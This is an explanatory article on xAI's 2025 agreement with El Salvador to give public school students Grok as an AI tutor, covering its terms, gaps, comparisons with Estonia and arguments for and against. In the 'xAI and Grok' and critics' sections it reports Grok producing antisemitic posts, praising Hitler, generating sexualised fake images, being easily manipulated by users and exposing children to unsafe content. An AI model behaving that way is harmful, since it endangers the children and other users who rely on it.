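# xAI and El Salvador's Grok tutoring project for public schools

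## The December 2025 agreement and its background

El Salvador's Grok tutoring project is a plan to give every public school student in the country a personal AI tutor. The government and xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, announced it on 11 December 2025. xAI (2025) promised that day to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over one million students within two years. Grok is xAI's language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies to the text it receives. The company's consumer chatbot has the same name. El Salvador has about six million inhabitants, so the plan would reach roughly one person in six by December 2027, if the two years run from the announcement.

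xAI called this the world's first nationwide AI education programme, which is generous. South Korea had brought AI-powered textbooks into schools in March 2025, and Estonia had begun a national programme with OpenAI's ChatGPT that September. xAI and the government also issued a longer joint release, which the Salvadoran business outlet Dinero printed in Spanish and the news site AI Spectrum India reposted in English. There the claim is narrower: El Salvador would become the first country to offer personalised AI tutoring in all of its public schools. No earlier programme seems to have covered a whole public school system in that way, so the narrower claim may well come true, provided the rollout happens.

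### The school system

The promised figures work out at about 200 students per school. Many rural schools are much smaller, with one teacher taking several grades in the same room. Galdamez (2025), in *El Salvador's Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration as Core to 2026 Public*, reports that Salvadorans complete an average of 7.4 years of schooling, but gives no source. Basic education lasts nine grades, so if the figure is right, the typical Salvadoran leaves before finishing it.

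PISA, the best-known measure of what students learn, is an international OECD test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. El Salvador first took part in 2022 and finished near the bottom of the 81 participating countries and economies. The test covers only 15-year-olds who are still in school and have reached at least the seventh grade. Many Salvadorans leave school early, so the result probably overstates what the country's 15-year-olds have learned.

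The government was already planning to use AI in schools before it announced the agreement with xAI. In mid-November 2025, four weeks before the announcement, education minister Karla Trigueros presented the 2026 budget to a legislative committee. Galdamez reported that she said AI tools would enter public classrooms in 2026 to support teachers, but did not explain how. The budget set aside $301.1 million for education reform projects, two thirds of it from foreign loans. The ministry would keep handing out tablets and computers, train 46,000 teachers in a new curriculum and distribute six million new textbooks. Its existing programme for devices and connectivity ran on Google platforms under a separate government agreement. Galdamez's account of the hearing does not mention xAI or Grok.

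The ministry was also already trying out AI tutors. A pilot in 171 public schools began around the middle of 2025 and uses other suppliers as well as xAI. Minero (2026) reported its results in September 2026 in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*. The pilot is part of a wider reform, backed by the World Bank, that grew from ten schools in 2024 to 1,000 in October 2026, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). The pilot and the Grok project are easy to confuse because both put "AI tutors" into Salvadoran public schools under the same president, but the pilot's results can't be attributed to Grok without evidence that Grok produced them.

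### Bukele's technology projects and his power

Nayib Bukele has been president since 2019. In its report on the xAI announcement, the Associated Press also mentioned two earlier projects. In 2021 El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, and in November 2025 Bukele announced an app, in partnership with Google, that would offer free virtual consultations with AI-assisted doctors.

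Most Salvadorans never took up bitcoin, and in January 2025, with a loan from the International Monetary Fund at stake, the legislature dropped the rule that businesses had to accept it. Children are more likely to use a tutor their teachers give them than shoppers were to use bitcoin. Still, the bitcoin project's record gives some reason to ask how many of the "one million students" in a launch announcement will be using the tutor two years later.

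The government has continued to court the AI industry since then. By June 2026 El Salvador belonged to Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI and its supply chains. The newspaper explainer *Qué es Pax Silica y cómo beneficia a El Salvador con IA* (2026) presented the alliance as a route to investment. In September 2026 the country approved special rules for AI and robotics projects. *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* (Alegria, 2026) reported that the rules declare such projects to be of public utility and let the state contract for them directly, which in procurement ordinarily means without a competitive tender.

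Few people in El Salvador could slow any of this down. In May 2021 Bukele's party used its new majority in the legislature to dismiss the attorney general and the judges of the country's constitutional court. The replacement judges allowed Bukele to stand for a second consecutive term, which he won by a landslide in 2024. In July 2025 the legislature amended the constitution to permit indefinite re-election. A state of emergency declared against the gangs has been in force since March 2022. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* noted that Bukele is very popular for having reduced violent crime, while human rights groups denounce abuses and say that thousands of innocent people are in prison. It also described changes that Bukele was pushing in schools, including new rules on discipline and courtesy and a ban on inclusive language, the forms some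 Spanish speakers use to avoid the generic masculine.

A president with that much control can order a tutor into 5,000 schools without years of negotiation, which is a large part of El Salvador's appeal to a company that wants to move quickly. The same concentration of power leaves few institutions able to make the government publish what it agreed to, or change course if the tutor turns out to be poor.

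### xAI and Grok

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build an AI that would be "truth seeking" and have a "rebellious streak" (Fortune, 2026). Its chatbot has been controversial ever since, for reasons including antisemitic posts and sexualised fake images of women. Some countries blocked it over the images.

The company that made the promise to El Salvador has since changed hands. In February 2026, less than two months after the announcement, SpaceX bought xAI. According to KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal as Musk looks to unify AI*, the deal valued the rocket and satellite company at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June. The AI business now trades as SpaceXAI, which Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, described as SpaceX's AI unit. (The name xAI remains the usual one for the party to the Salvadoran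 agreement.)

Musk kept control of SpaceX. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) put his share of the votes at 84.3 percent before the sale and about 83.6 percent after it, enough to elect the whole board. He told Salvadorans that "an entire generation" would get the most advanced AI, and he can still decide whether it does. But the project is now part of a listed company with outside shareholders, and neither of the December 2025 texts addresses what happens to the project if xAI is sold.

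New versions of Grok come out quickly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and said the company was pitching it more as a tool for coding and workplace tasks than as a consumer chatbot. Grok 4.6 followed in August, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) described it as the company's flagship.

People can use these models through the Grok chatbot, in an app or on Musk's social network X. Software developers can also connect their own programs to the models, so a student might type into a school platform with the ministry's logo and receive text from Grok without opening the chatbot. "Grok" in a press release about schools could mean either arrangement. The two differ considerably in what a child can do and who sets the limits.

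### How a language model becomes a tutor

A language model on its own is a mediocre tutor, because it will usually give a student the answer to a homework question, which is often the least useful thing to get. Developers make an AI tutor by controlling what goes into the model and checking what comes out. Suppose a ten-year-old writes that one half plus one third makes two fifths. The tutoring software looks up the pages on adding fractions in the national curriculum or the textbook and sends them to the model with the child's answer, so that the explanation uses the method and vocabulary of the child's class. It adds standing instructions from the developers that the student never sees, which might tell the model to ask what the child did before correcting it, or to hold back the final answer until the second attempt. (xAI publishes the instructions for its consumer Grok assistant and for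 the Grok bot on X, so outsiders can see what such texts look like.) It also attaches a record of the student's progress, which might show that this child got four of the last five problems with unlike denominators wrong. The model uses all of this to write a reply. Filters then check the exchange for sexual material, signs of self-harm and whatever else the developers have decided to catch before anything appears on the screen. The software updates the record and uses it to pick the next exercise.

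Most of the personalisation therefore happens outside the model. Grok is the same program for every child in the country, but each child has a different record, and the curriculum material adapts the tutor to El Salvador. A tutor can therefore be weak even if its model is strong. A government that holds the curriculum material, instructions, filters and records can replace one company's model with another's fairly easily, while a government that rents the whole package from one supplier may have to start again. The December 2025 texts do not assign any of these parts to anyone.

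### What the two parties agreed to do

The public knows the terms only from the two texts of 11 December, xAI's short statement and the longer joint release. They overlap heavily, but only xAI's statement gives the figure of one million students, and only the joint release includes a promise to set up systems of governance and auditing. Both describe a partnership between xAI and the government of El Salvador, but neither mentions the education ministry, which runs the schools, or identifies any signed document.

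The central promise is tutoring that follows the national curriculum and adjusts to each student's pace, preferences and level of mastery. The Spanish version has "estilo" (style) instead of "preferences". Software can estimate pace and mastery from a student's answers, but the case for adapting to style is weaker, because psychologists have mostly found no benefit from matching lessons to a student's supposed learning style. The texts do not specify subjects, grades or weekly hours. The curriculum was also about to change. Trigueros had just told lawmakers that the ministry would replace "outdated curricula" and retrain teachers to match. A tutor built on the old curriculum would already be out of date when it launched, and one built on the new curriculum would have to wait for it or be developed alongside it.

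xAI wrote of "thousands of teachers as collaborative partners", and the Spanish release calls them "aliados fundamentales" (fundamental allies). Neither text gives teachers a defined role, such as seeing a student's conversations, choosing the exercises or switching the tutor off during a lesson. The ministry counted 46,000 teachers to train, but neither text commits to training them to use Grok.

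The two parties would also develop the system together, and xAI said the work would yield new methods, datasets and frameworks to guide the use of AI in classrooms around the world. The English version of the joint release adds that the methods will be "validated" and that the products will include "regulatory practices". The Spanish version has no equivalent of "validated". That word is the closest thing in either text to a commitment to find out whether the tutor works, and it is missing from the version that Salvadoran parents and teachers would have read.

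The wording could describe a dataset of exercises with worked solutions in Salvadoran Spanish, which would be harmless and useful. It could also describe one containing millions of children's questions, mistakes and private remarks, with or without their names.

In the joint release, xAI and the government commit to establishing "governance, auditing, and safety frameworks" for the responsible use of AI in classrooms. This is the most substantial protection in either text, but the frameworks are still to be written. Neither text sets a date for them, names an auditor, or requires them to be in place before students start using Grok. xAI would help write the frameworks, as is common when a technology is new and the supplier knows it best, so it would help set the standard by which it is later judged.

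The joint release then describes Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI companion". This is company language, and SpaceX also used a version of it with investors, listing a "truth-seeking" model among its strengths in the prospectus. As a term of an agreement, the phrase commits xAI to little. A school system could ask for a maximum error rate on questions from its own textbooks, measured each school term, and could reject a new version of the model that did worse. Neither text contains such a provision.

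In the joint release, Bukele called El Salvador "a testbed for innovation", which the Spanish release renders as "laboratorio" (laboratory). A charitable reading is that he was offering to try something that larger, slower countries would not, with benefits for everyone if it worked. xAI also stood to gain from a test. The joint release presents the project as a way for the company to become a global leader in large AI deployments, and xAI ended its own statement by inviting other governments with "transformative projects" to get in touch. The parties did not announce how they would measure success or when they would stop if the results were bad, though a test normally has both.

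### What the published texts leave open

The Tico Times wrote at the time that xAI had not explained the technical details. The commercial and legal details were also undisclosed, and most still are a year later.

The only remark on price has come from someone who is not a party to the agreement. In an interview that circulated at the end of August 2026, Jen Kha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that El Salvador had put Grok into its schools for free. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in xAI, so Kha may have been well informed but was not a neutral observer. *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that Musk shared a post about the interview with the comment "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador", and that Bukele replied that there would be great news on the subject in a week. Neither man confirmed or corrected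 the remark about price in that exchange. Within the week Bukele was publicising test results from the pilot, which did not concern price.

"Free" could mean that students pay nothing, as with most things in a public school, or that the government pays xAI nothing, either now or for an introductory period. At an illustrative price of one dollar per student per month, one million students would cost El Salvador $12 million a year, about 4 percent of its 2026 budget for education reform projects. xAI's side of the business is losing money. SpaceX's prospectus shows that its AI segment lost $1.24 billion in 2025 and $609 million in the first three months of 2026, before interest, tax and depreciation. A company can afford to give away a showcase project while it is raising capital, but it might still charge for the project by the third year.

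| Open term | In the texts of 11 December 2025 | Disclosed since, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Nothing | Kha's remark that it was free, without confirmation from either party |
| Who pays | Nothing | Nothing specific to Grok |
| Text of the contract | A "partnership", with no document named | No published text known |
| Model version | "Grok", described as a frontier model | xAI has launched newer models, with no public commitment on which one schools get |
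| Minimum age | None; Musk spoke of "every student" | Nothing known |
| Devices and internet access | Nothing | Nothing specific to Grok; the ministry has its own device programme |
| Ownership of data | Datasets to be made jointly, with no owner named | Nothing known |
| Penalties for failure | Nothing | Nothing known |
| Exit | A two-year rollout, with no end date or way out | Nothing known |

Devices are the least worrying of these gaps, because the ministry was buying tablets and computers anyway and could use them with any supplier's software. A reliable internet connection is harder to get. A model of Grok's size runs in distant data centres, so it will work poorly in a school with poor internet, however many tablets the school owns. The rural children singled out in both texts are the most likely to attend such schools.

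The missing model version is a problem because a ministry could test one version of Grok in March, find it suitable for nine-year-olds, and have another running by August. The new version may well be better at mathematics, but it may also respond differently to the same instructions or answer requests that the old one refused. Software buyers usually deal with this by fixing a version for a set period, or by requiring notice and a new test before any change. SpaceX warned investors in the prospectus that changing laws could force it to alter its AI products, so updates might come for reasons unrelated to Salvadoran schools.

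Students' ages raise a similar problem. Salvadoran public schools take children from about four years old to the end of their teens. "Every student" cannot sensibly include children who are too young to read and type questions to a chatbot, so somebody must already have set a cutoff or will have to. The cutoff determines how many of the one million students the tutor can reach and what kind of filters it needs.

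The student records would affect how easily El Salvador could stop using Grok. After two years of daily use, they would be the most valuable part of the system, because the personalisation depends on them. If xAI holds them in its own format, the government becomes less able to refuse a price rise with each school term. The ministry can reconsider its choice of Grok if it holds the records and can export them. A single clause would settle both points, and it may exist in a document that the public has not seen.

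### Estonia's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI and the government of Estonia gave more detail than xAI and El Salvador did when they announced a similar project in February 2025. They said that Estonian secondary schools would get ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for educational institutions, starting in September 2025 with students in the tenth and eleventh grades, who are mostly 16 and 17 years old. Estonia made the project part of a national programme called AI Leap, which a foundation runs with public and private money, and said the first year would include about 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers. Under OpenAI's standard terms for ChatGPT Edu, the company does not train its models on what users type by default.

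The Estonian material does not include a full contract either, and it does not show that students learned more. But unlike parents in San Salvador, parents in Tallinn could find out from public sources which product their children would use, at what age, and what the supplier would do with the conversations.

Estonia's project was also much easier. It started with older teenagers, about one fiftieth as many students as El Salvador was targeting, in a school system whose PISA results are among the best in Europe, and it used a chatbot that most students of that age could have used at home. El Salvador proposed to cover every age at once, with a tutor that the partners still had to develop, for children who on average start much further behind. Students who already read well and know some algebra can often tell when a chatbot has gone wrong, but a nine-year-old who reads poorly usually cannot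 and has to rely on the filters, the teacher and the terms negotiated beforehand.

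## The case for the project

Supporters base their case on the same conditions that make the project harder in El Salvador than in Estonia. They argue that children who are far behind, in schools where one teacher takes several grades, have the most to gain from patient individual help and are the least likely to get it from a person. Bukele and Musk argue that a good enough AI lets a poor country skip much of the slow work of building a school system, while the World Bank, the other lenders and the education ministry want to do that work faster, with AI as one of the tools.

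### Skipping stages of development

xAI quoted Bukele as saying in the December 2025 announcement that "nations can leapfrog directly to the top" through bold policy and strategic vision. The Spanish version in Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo* is milder. There, Bukele says that countries can take "saltos gigantes" (giant leaps), which does not imply that they can skip the stages in between.

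The usual example of leapfrogging is the telephone. Many poor countries never ran landlines to most homes and went straight to mobile phones. This worked because a mobile network does not need a landline in every house, and because a mobile phone is better for most purposes. In schools, El Salvador would skip the decades that richer countries spent recruiting and training good teachers. The comparison holds only if an AI tutor can work without those teachers.

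Bukele cited his security record as a precedent in December 2025 and again when he publicised the pilot's results in September 2026. Salvadorans have seen violent crime fall within a few years, after decades in which the gangs looked permanent, so they have some reason to believe that other old problems could be solved as quickly. The precedent shows that this government can carry out a large national programme quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that it can improve learning. A government can order arrests and deliver tablets, but for a child to understand fractions, that child and usually a teacher must put in many hours of work.

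Bukele has also given a slower timetable than the two years in the Grok announcement. El Salvador in English's *Sowing Today to Reap Tomorrow* reports that in July 2026 he spoke of sowing now "to reap the fruits in a decade", and added that people would already see the tree grow. (The site covers the government favourably and mostly paraphrases Bukele.) Ten years is still quick for a school system.

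### Scarce teachers and cheap tutoring

The economics of the project are probably the best argument for it, but neither Bukele nor Musk seems to have explained them in public. The closest the December statement comes is xAI's promise of "world-class education" for every child, in the countryside as well as the cities.

A teacher with 30 students and a five-hour school day could give each student ten minutes of individual attention, but would then have no time to teach the class together. Families with money hire tutors, but El Salvador could not hire enough for every student. If a full-time tutor gave 25 one-hour sessions a week, a weekly hour for a million students would take 40,000 tutors, nearly as many as the 46,000 teachers the ministry plans to train. Even at an illustrative wage of $500 a month, they would cost $240 million a year, about 80 percent of the 2026 budget for education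 reform projects. Software at a dollar per student per month would cost $12 million a year.

These are rough numbers, and the software figure leaves out tablets, electricity and internet access. Heavy use also costs the supplier more than light use, because every reply uses computing power. But the gap is twentyfold, so the software would still be cheaper even if the estimates were quite far off. It can also reach villages that no qualified tutor would move to, and it is available in the evening. When the developers improve it, every school gets the improvement at once, whereas a ministry has to train each new teacher from the beginning.

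Supporters argue that the tutor does not have to be as good as a good human one. A child in a one-teacher school has no human tutor, so the fair comparison is with a textbook and a share of a busy teacher's attention. This is their best reply to the objection that chatbots make mistakes, and it works as long as the mistakes are rare or the child can recover from them. A tutor that confidently teaches a wrong method could leave a child worse off than a textbook would.

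The World Bank accepts much of this reasoning. In a 2024 brief on Latin America and the Caribbean, it said that AI tutors allow teaching fitted to individual needs "to be delivered at scale". It listed nine uses of AI, including AI tutors, feedback for teachers and matching teachers to vacancies.

### Moving first

To supporters, one reason to start in El Salvador is that xAI has to persuade only the national government. A company that wanted to give every American child the same tutor would have to persuade most of the country's roughly 13,000 school districts. Starting in El Salvador also gives a small country attention from a leading AI company that it could not otherwise expect. If xAI really does develop the system with the Salvadorans, they can shape a product that larger countries will later buy ready-made.

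Jen Kha of Andreessen Horowitz made a version of this case in the interview that led to the 30 August 2026 exchange on X. According to Martínez, Kha said that some countries were adopting AI faster than the United States, gave South Korea and El Salvador as examples, and called Bukele "super aggressive" in using AI. South Korea is an awkward example for schools because its AI textbooks lost their status as official textbooks in August 2025, five months after they reached classrooms.

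Musk made the shortest case for the project in his comment on the interview, "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador", which credited Grok alone. Bukele promised news in reply, and on 5 September he publicised the pilot's test scores in *The participating students achieved results comparable to the averages in Sweden* (Bukele, 2026), predicting that El Salvador would "inspire the world" in a few years. Bukele credited a pilot that "includes tutors with Artificial Intelligence" and did not mention Grok, but anyone who had followed the exchange would have attributed the scores to Grok.

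The project has begun to attract attention in other countries. In *La experiencia de El Salvador para mejorar los aprendizajes*, published in the Dominican newspaper Diario Libre, Hernández (2026) wrote that the reported figures showed important possibilities for raising students' performance, but warned readers to distinguish the experiment from the state of the Salvadoran school system as a whole.

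### The lenders' argument

The World Bank's programme in El Salvador, AprendES, covers public school students in grades 2 to 11. A US$501 million loan pays for a little under half of the total cost. The World Bank (2026) announced the programme on 31 March and divided the work into three areas.

Teachers would get detailed lesson plans with matching materials, an approach known as structured pedagogy, and students who have fallen behind in reading or mathematics would get remedial teaching. Principals would coach their teachers more actively. Regular assessments and better information systems would let the ministry see which schools are improving. Schools would also get internet access, working devices and digital platforms.

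Each part is supposed to make the others more useful. An assessment might show that half of a fifth-grade class cannot subtract reliably. The remedial programme then gives those students the lessons they missed, and a tutor on a tablet provides far more practice than a teacher has time to mark. Without the assessment, the tablet may well drill the class in fifth-grade work that half the students cannot follow.

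Carine Clert, the World Bank's country manager for El Salvador and Costa Rica, said that tools "such as artificial intelligence" could personalise learning, strengthen teaching and improve decisions in the school system. Finance minister Jerson Posada called education spending an investment in "the professionalization and employability of the next generation" and did not mention AI. The loan's formal objectives do not mention it either. *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, an entry in the Early Warning System database of development lending, lists the objectives as faster learning in basic education, better teaching practice and the use of technology across the system.

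The lenders' best answer to sceptics is that under AprendES, the country's first Program-for-Results loan, the Bank pays when the government shows that it has reached agreed targets. An ordinary project loan covers the cost of agreed purchases, so a government can draw the money by buying tablets that nobody uses. No comparable terms are public for the Grok agreement. But the Bank ties its payments to the effective use of technology and to stronger institutions as well as to progress in learning, so it could pay out some of the money before students learn more.

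World Bank staff have been making the broader argument for some time. *The Binding Constraint on AI in Education Is Not Technology* (2026), by Jaime Saavedra, a former education minister of Peru, and Ezequiel Molina, locates the constraint in organisational culture. Saavedra and Molina also complain that debates about AI in poorer countries stall on missing infrastructure, so that rich systems go ahead "and everyone else waits". Bukele could make the same complaint, but they draw a different lesson from it. The World Bank's *Scaling AI in Education Systems* is more explicit about the order of work, starting with trusted data and sound institutions and building AI applications on them. The Grok agreement reverses that order by committing to deploy first and develop governance frameworks later.

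The World Bank's trial of an AI tutor in Latin America has been small. Its report *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) describes an AI mathematics tutor and a career coach that have reached about 4,500 students in 85 schools in Lima since 2025, alongside short courses in AI for teachers and principals. xAI promised to reach more than 200 times as many students in about two years.

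The education ministry's public position is close to the Bank's. Galdamez reported for El Salvador Info that principals would receive leadership training, in addition to the AI support for teachers that Trigueros had described to lawmakers. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) reports that the ministry described AI as one part of the pilot, along with other technology, new teaching methods and support for teachers.

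Two regional lenders back parts of the wider effort. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) is paying for work on problems that no tutor can fix, such as students dropping out and children returning from abroad who need help to re-enter school. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) lists CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, among the institutions that support efforts to strengthen the school system. This support does not amount to an endorsement of AI tutors or of Grok.

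### What each argument needs to be true

Bukele and Musk's argument depends on the tutor working without expert supervision. If a skilled teacher has to sit beside it, catch its errors and decide what each child does next, the country still has to find those teachers. This premise is uncomfortable because the tutor is most valuable where teaching is weakest, and its errors may go unnoticed in those schools. The lenders' argument is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies on teachers who can follow a lesson plan and read a report on who is struggling, which a ministry can teach in a few months. But it also depends on good training, and training 46,000 people well is much harder than putting them through a course.

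Both arguments depend on students using the tutor to think. Children who are behind have often stopped asking for help, so a tutor that waits for questions will mostly serve children who are already doing well. Under the lenders' plan, a teacher can set aside an hour for the tutor and check who took part. In a school that relies on the software alone, the software has to hold a bored child's attention without a teacher's help.

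Spanish is the smallest problem, because it is one of the languages with the most text for a model to learn from, and the leading models write it fluently. Following the national curriculum is harder, because somebody has to supply the tutor with the right materials and test its answers against them. The Bank's plan at least pays for lesson materials and assessments that could serve this purpose. xAI promised "curriculum-aligned" tutoring without describing how it would achieve this.

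The lenders' argument has its own demanding premise, that the state can reproduce the whole package in thousands of schools, and Bukele has embraced it. The pilot schools already had buildings, connections and willing communities. In Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026), Bukele answers that the government can install connectivity, improve buildings and train teachers elsewhere. This is a fair point about connectivity and buildings, which money can buy, but willing communities are harder to supply. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools* (2026) reports that Bukele calls the pilot a "proof of concept" and accepts that national tests will show whether the gains spread, with adjustments to follow if they do not.

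### How much credit AI deserves

The two sides agree that education can improve quickly, but they differ over the cause. According to Diario La Página's *Banco Mundial resalta avances educativos de El Salvador* (2026), the World Bank concluded in September that change in education need not take decades. The Bank's explanation, as quoted in Periódico Equilibrium's *Banco Mundial reconoce avances en la educación en El Salvador* (2026), credits high-quality technical work, rigorous implementation and the belief that all children can learn, but does not include AI.

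Bukele has moved towards the Bank's view, at least when pressed. On 7 September, two days after the celebratory post, he wrote a series of replies to critics. Carranza (2026), in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*, reports that he acknowledged the improvements could not be attributed to AI tutors alone, since the pilot schools also got better infrastructure, connectivity and teacher training. El Salvador in English (2026) adds that teacher attendance had reportedly risen and that Bukele counted this as part of the programme's effect. He granted that nobody had shown that AI caused the improvements, and that separating the effects would take a different kind of study. If teachers did come to work more often, that alone could explain part of any gain.

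The government's spending also fits the lenders' argument better than the argument about cheap software. *El Salvador alcanza niveles educativos de Suecia y Alemania con 171 escuelas* (Gómez Villegas, 2026) reports that the government announced education spending of more than $3 billion a year, over 8 percent of national output. In October Bukele presented the programme Mi Nueva Escuela (My New School) as a comprehensive reform. *El Salvador invertirá US$200 millones en 100 escuelas* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reports that it costs an average of $2 million per school. At that rate, 5,000 schools would cost $10 billion.

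How much credit AI deserves affects what the government should do next. If Musk is right that Grok is providing the schooling, El Salvador should put it into the remaining schools as fast as it can supply tablets, without waiting for teacher training. If the Bank is right, another company's model could replace Grok, and a school without the lesson plans, trained teachers and an internet connection should wait until it has them. Bukele now describes the reform much as the Bank does, but his promise to reach every public school within 18 months fits Musk's view better.

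## The case against the project

Replacing xAI with another supplier would fully satisfy some of the project's critics and do nothing for others. Child safety reviewers object to Grok itself, while teachers' unions object to the government's priorities when many schools still need repairs and staff. Other critics worry about what Bukele and Musk could together teach a million children, or object to a foreign company testing its product on a whole school population. Press coverage tends to mix these complaints. For example, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* (2025) moves within a few paragraphs from Grok's offensive posts to mass incarceration.

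### Grok is the wrong model for children

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, is the best-known critic of Grok on these grounds. Robbie Torney, who leads its AI assessments, told Education Week (2026) that Grok's answers to students ranged from perpetuating unsafe ideas to putting users "in actual harm's way". The chatbot is also bad at recognising children, who can easily open features such as a "conspiracy mode". X, the social network that carries Grok, did not respond to the magazine's questions.

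Torney was warning teachers about students who use the consumer chatbot. To use this warning against the Salvadoran project, critics have to show that the same faults would reach the classroom, and some of them wouldn't. A school platform can get each child's age from the enrolment list and doesn't need a conspiracy mode. Faults that come from Grok's training are harder to remove, because the same model generates the replies whichever program the child uses, and filters catch only what their developers thought to look for. Critics can also argue from the company's record without settling any technical question. xAI released those features to the public with weak age checks, and under the December 2025 agreement it would help write the safety rules for schools.

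The objection also holds only if El Salvador could have had a safer model on similar terms, which it probably could. Even if Grok is free, a competitor at a dollar per student per month would cost only a small part of the education reform budget.

Using another supplier would therefore address this objection, and so might using a version of Grok that had passed independent tests designed with children in mind. Common Sense Media does not oppose AI tutors in general. In 2023 it gave good marks to Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy built on OpenAI's models.

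Musk and xAI have mostly responded to criticism by promising fixes. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that the company was addressing the problem. A model that users can easily manipulate is poorly suited to teenagers, many of whom will try to do so.

### The schools need other things first

Most of the Salvadoran criticism is of this kind, and much of it comes from teachers' organisations. In October 2026, Paz Zetino of the association Bases Magisteriales said that technology by itself was not solving the schools' problems. By Zetino's count, the government had started work at 1,004 schools and handed 140 of them, about one in seven, back to their communities (Diario Co Latino, *La tecnología, por sí sola, no está resolviendo los problemas educativos*, 2026). A year earlier, the association had complained that 73,000 students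 were learning in unsuitable places (El Salvador Now, *Bases Magisteriales decries 73000 students learning in inadequate conditions*, 2025).

Critics also complain about staffing. Díaz (2025), in *La educación en El Salvador tiene menos estudiantes, profesores, escuelas y presupuesto*, described a system with fewer students, teachers and schools and a smaller budget. The Frente Magisterial Salvadoreño, another teachers' organisation, said the remaining teachers were covering for colleagues who had retired. Diario Co Latino's *Bases Magisteriales denuncian crisis salarial, de salud y despidos* (2026) added complaints about stagnant pay, exhausting hours and job cuts without due process. In September 2026 the ministry began recruiting in-person tutors from El Salvador and abroad. Diario Co Latino's *Despidieron a miles de maestros experimentados, ahora el MINED busca a tutores* (2026) called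 this a contradiction because the ministry had dismissed thousands of experienced teachers. The recruitment also suggests the ministry does not expect software to do all the tutoring.

These organisations are in dispute with the government over jobs and pay, and Diario Co Latino is a left-wing paper that often carries their side. They have also been warning of a crisis for years. In January 2024, Bases Magisteriales spoke of a "deep crisis", which it blamed at the time on previous governments (El Salvador Now, *Teachers' Union*, 2024). By August 2026, it was saying that the school system was at one of the most critical moments in its history (Diario Co Latino, *Bases Magisteriales señala crisis educativa y hostigamiento a docentes*, 2026). Because these warnings are so constant, they are little evidence about AI tutors in particular. The government has conceded the point about buildings,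 though. Díaz reports that the then education minister told lawmakers in 2025 that school repairs were going too slowly.

Leaking school roofs are a reason to refuse the tutors only if the two are linked, and money is a weak link. If Grok is free, the project takes little from the repair budget, and even the $12 million a year that a paid tutor might cost would rebuild only six schools at the average cost of Mi Nueva Escuela. Political attention is a more plausible link. In Diario Co Latino's *Economía e IA* (2026), the columnist Leonel Herrera attacked Bukele for celebrating the AI-tutor pilot while, according to a consumer foundation, 41.7 percent of Salvadorans had trouble affording food. That is a fair complaint about what Bukele chooses to talk about, but it counts against the tutors only if food policy would have been better without them.

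The best version of the objection is that an AI tutor achieves little in a school without enough teachers or a working internet connection. The government seems to have accepted this when it chose pilot schools that already had buildings and internet access, but the Grok agreement promises to reach thousands of schools that might not have qualified for the pilot.

The World Bank's *From fear to opportunity* discusses whether promoting AI is irresponsible when schools lack minimum conditions, and calls this "a false choice". It argues that technology can close the gaps faster by training teachers better and getting materials to remote areas quickly. That is true of training and materials if the school can get online to receive them. Supporters can also point out that the pilot pays for more than software. That is a good defense of the pilot, but neither published text of the Grok agreement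 commits anyone to provide the same things.

Teachers also say nobody consulted them. According to Bases Magisteriales and the union SIMEDUCO, Article 30 of the Teaching Career Law requires consultation with teachers through their organisations. El Salvador Now's *Educators, Unions Await Details on Curriculum Overhaul* (2025) reports that, less than three weeks before the Grok announcement, both groups accused the ministry of ignoring this requirement over the new curriculum. The unions had repeatedly asked to meet Trigueros, without success. ANDES 21 de Junio, the national association of Salvadoran educators, said the ministry had disregarded proposals the association submitted about three years earlier.

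Hostility to AI does not explain these complaints. Teachers in the same article wanted the new textbooks to cover the use of AI. Bases Magisteriales attacked the ministry's "Educational Modernisation Project" in August 2026 over labour rights, according to Diario Co Latino's *Bases Magisteriales denuncia vulneraciones laborales por reformas del MINEDUCYT* (2026).

Consultation would have practical benefits too. The Frente Magisterial complained in July 2026 that the Aprendes learning platform had no adaptations for students with special educational needs, according to Diario Co Latino's *Gremio magisterial denuncia deficiencias en infraestructura y retrocesos en la educación* (2026). A special-needs teacher could have pointed that out before the launch. But complaining may carry a risk. El Salvador Now's *Bases Magisteriales reports at least 14 teachers dismissed in the past week* (2026)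 says the association suspected the number was higher because many of those affected were afraid to speak publicly. Teachers are the people best placed to notice a tutor's wrong answers, but they may also keep quiet about them if they fear for their jobs.

Replacing Grok with another company's model wouldn't help with any of these problems. A better-designed tutor would help somewhat if it ran on a shared tablet, kept working when the connection dropped and let the teacher choose the exercises, but it still couldn't repair a school or replace a missing teacher.

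### Bukele and Musk should not control what children learn

IBTimes UK reports that unnamed critics fear Grok will add to "control, surveillance and ideological influence" under a government already known for authoritarian tendencies. The objection is more a suspicion than an argument when stated this broadly, but there is a good argument behind it.

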